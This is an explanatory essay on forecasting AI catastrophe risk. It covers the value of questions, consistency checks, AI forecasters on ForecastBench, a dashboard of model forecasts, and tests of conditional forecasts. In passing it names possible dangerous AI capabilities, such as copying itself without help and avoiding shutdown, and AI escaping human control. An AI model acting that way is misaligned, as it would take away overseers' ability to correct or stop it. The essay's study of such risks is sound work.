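A question's value is how much its answer is expected to improve the forecast. Under the log score, where lower is better, the skeptic expects to score 0.056 now and 0.051 after learning whether the sign appeared. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would bring the score to zero, so the question has about 9% of the value of knowing the outcome. In the institute's matching example, a concerned forecaster starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% after a reassuring event with a 20% chance, or to 29.7% without it. That question has about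 5% of the value of knowing the outcome. In the 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned researchers, at least half of each group had a question with 5–10% or more of that value.

The most informative questions were mostly different for the two groups. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The skeptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and about AI seeking power in harmful ways. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities, the subjects on which forecasters have the longest records, were of little use to either group. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds.

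One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A hypothetical example shows why the gap between a concerned forecaster and a skeptic closes so little. The concerned forecaster gives the finding a 50% chance and would put the risk at 24% with it and 16% without it, so their current forecast is 20%. The skeptic gives the finding a 20% chance and would put the risk at 3% with it and 0.5% without it, so their current forecast is 1%. The gap between them starts at 19 points and would widen to 21 with the finding or narrow to 15.5 without it. If the chance of the finding is 35%, midway between their two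 estimates, the expected gap is 17.4 points.

The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about what the evaluators will find. If both had given the finding the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points, since each person's present estimate is already the average of their two later ones. The institute similarly argues that if two sides could expect one question to remove most of their disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

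Most of the debate's questions resolve in 2030, and there seems to be no published account of any resolving so far. A question like the one about METR can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Several answers should be more informative than one, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the questions were related, so nobody can simply add up how informative each one is. In a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute looked for better questions, partly by interviewing 24 people, most of them experts, according to its report.

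One forecast related to biological risk has already been tested. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalists estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then gave models the test and found that they already matched the team, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

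If the experts meant their answers, their estimates should now be closer to 1.5%, unless they think the other abilities are still missing. Their estimates could fall almost to where they began if developers added safeguards and governments made screening of synthetic genetic material compulsory, since their median forecast under those conditions was 0.4%. The result shows that the respondents expected the ability too late, but not whether it makes an epidemic five times as likely. Ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence against that increase, because the chance of seeing none is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one.

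### Contradictions between answers

Some mistakes in a forecast are visible before it resolves. A person who gives catastrophe a 1% chance every year, provided it hasn't already happened, is committed to a 63% chance over a century, because the chance of 100 safe years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If they say 1% for the century, they have ignored how risk accumulates, and if they add up the years and say 100%, they have counted the risk in later years as if the earlier ones were sure to be safe.

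An organizer can check several other rules in the same way. A later deadline can't lower the probability, and a catastrophe caused by AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. An estimate with no condition has to equal the average of the estimates under each condition, weighted by how likely each condition is.

Removing a contradiction can improve a forecast whatever happens. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general and 10% for the same outcome specifically through loss of control. Different people answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that any one respondent contradicted themselves. Suppose one person gave both answers, then replaced each with 7.5%. The table shows the sum of the squared errors on the two questions (lower is better).

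| What happens | 10% and 5% | 7.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| No such outcome | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| AI causes it through loss of control | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |
| AI causes it in another way | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |

The repaired answers score better in every row, although the person has learned nothing about AI. The gain is small in the first two rows, and 7.5% could still be far from what the evidence supports. A forecaster can also easily be consistent without knowledge, by giving every catastrophe a 0% chance whatever the true risks are.

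### AI forecasters on short-range questions

Checking a forecaster for contradictions requires many answers, which tires people but not AI systems. AI systems also now match top human forecasters on short-range questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported on an earlier update of ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters were modestly ahead, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

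The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers these a better test of judgment than questions about data series, on which AI had matched superforecasters in May. It describes the overall result as parity rather than a win for AI.

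Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection to using superforecasters' answers from 2024. It adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams forecast better. The institute acknowledges that comparing new systems with old answers becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the market price that ForecastBench shows them.

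In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who repeated the displayed market price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50. The superforecasters, who also saw a price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5, hardly better than a coin toss, without it. So Cassi's system probably adds something to the market price, but many ordinary models depend on that price, and no market has a tested record on catastrophes decades away.

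Other contests also suggest that AI now forecasts about as well as top humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is now close to top humans but likens some recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

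AI forecasters have done worse on questions about AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI has since solved one. An AI system may therefore inherit the human tendency to underestimate AI, which is the most important subject for catastrophe forecasts.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

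In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models directly about catastrophe. Its dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), collects new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard reports the median forecast of the four models with the highest scores on an index of general ability, counting only one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

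The table gives the launch forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute published for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The last column, calculated from the first, shows the average yearly risk from AI since the previous deadline.

| Deadline | From AI, models | From AI, 2026 expert panel | From any cause, models | Yearly risk from AI, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | Not reported | 0.04% | 0.01% |
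| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 0.14% |

These forecasts pass the simplest checks. The probabilities rise with later deadlines, and the risk from AI is always below the total. They imply that the yearly risk rises about 14-fold after the first year, doubles again after 2030 and halves after 2050. This is consistent with expecting AI to become far more powerful within a few years and people to learn to control it later. The pattern still needs an explanation, which a reader can look for in the models' stated reasons.

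The institute also asks the models how capable the best AI will be in six months, and how a better or worse result would change the risk. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. If that factor held on average for the better half of possible results, the factor for the worse half would have to average 0.58 for the model's forecasts to be consistent.

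The institute presents automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people and describes forecasts that depend on policy as preliminary. It says the models' short-range record gives "some basis" for taking their forecasts seriously. It also warns that the dashboard's forecasts of smaller AI incidents include those that qualify through illness or economic damage rather than deaths. The short-range record can't show whether a forecast of 6% by 2050 is better than the panel's 2%. Under either forecast, the world would very likely reach 2050 without a catastrophe.

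### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

AI systems often agree about distant events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one system whether Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave a probability of 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The similar answers suggest that the systems are consistent, but all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

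Kauk's November 2026 study is the largest comparison on AI risk. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the survey of AI researchers, without giving them web access. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

How much is the agreement of 241 models worth? If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

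n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models are equivalent to about ten independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to two, and the dashboard's four models are equivalent to 1.6. Nobody can measure the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, because that requires outcomes. It can't be inferred from the narrow range of answers either, since models that share an error agree just as closely as models that are all correct.

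The models are likely to share errors because the text they have in common includes published estimates of AI risk. In Kauk's study, 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The dashboard's models could also find the expert panel's answers on the web, or the dashboard's own forecasts from earlier weeks. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, altered by how developers train models to behave.

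The models' estimates weren't just copies of the survey's median, which was 5% for that question. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest prices to 13% at the most expensive. More capable models might estimate the danger more accurately, or they might have learned more from the writing of people who worry about it. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models but no higher, and more reasoning barely changed the answers.

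Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answer changes. If the answer fell from 10% to 1%, the original probably repeated those estimates. If it stayed at 10%, it could still reflect the level of worry in arguments that people make without numbers, so developers might have to withhold those as well.

### Tests of conditional and long-range forecasts

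A government deciding whether to restrict AI wants to know how the restriction would change the risk of catastrophe. Forecasts of the risk if it restricts AI and if it doesn't won't show this, because governments mostly restrict AI when things are already going badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI proves alarming, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it seems safe, with a 1% risk. The government would restrict AI 80% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second, and a restriction would halve the risk in both. A perfect forecaster would then put the risk at 6.6% if the government restricts AI and 1.4% if it doesn't, so the restriction would look harmful even though it halves the risk.

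Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that a policy starts immediately, with everything else unchanged. In one example, the overall risk is 2.9% without any restriction and 1.45% with immediate restriction. Nobody will observe both futures, so no outcome can show whether a forecaster estimated the difference correctly.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were gradually improving at conditional questions but were still worse at them than top superforecasters. They expected results from a better test within a few months.

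Some of the institute's researchers also test forecasters with a computer game. ForecastBench-Sim, by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations compete. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game and answer questions about its future, and the researchers then let the game continue. They can ask about any number of turns ahead without waiting decades for an answer. They can also return to the same saved game, change one thing and compare the results to measure the effect of that change directly.

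Replaying a game also helps test forecasts of rare events, too few of which occur in ordinary forecasting tournaments. If a civilization collapses in 40 of 10,000 replays from the same starting point, the true probability is about 0.4%, give or take 0.12 percentage points. Researchers could then see that a forecast of 3% was too high and that one in a million was far too low.

Freeciv has fixed rules, and a model may have read a good deal about how its games usually go, but no one has comparable rules or past cases for AI that escapes human control. Alexander hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to conditional or causal ones will be similar in the game and in the real world, even if real forecasts are harder overall. Researchers can check part of this by comparing the drop on conditional questions in Freeciv with the drop on real ones whose conditions come true. For forecasts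 decades ahead, they will have few real outcomes to compare with the game for a long time.
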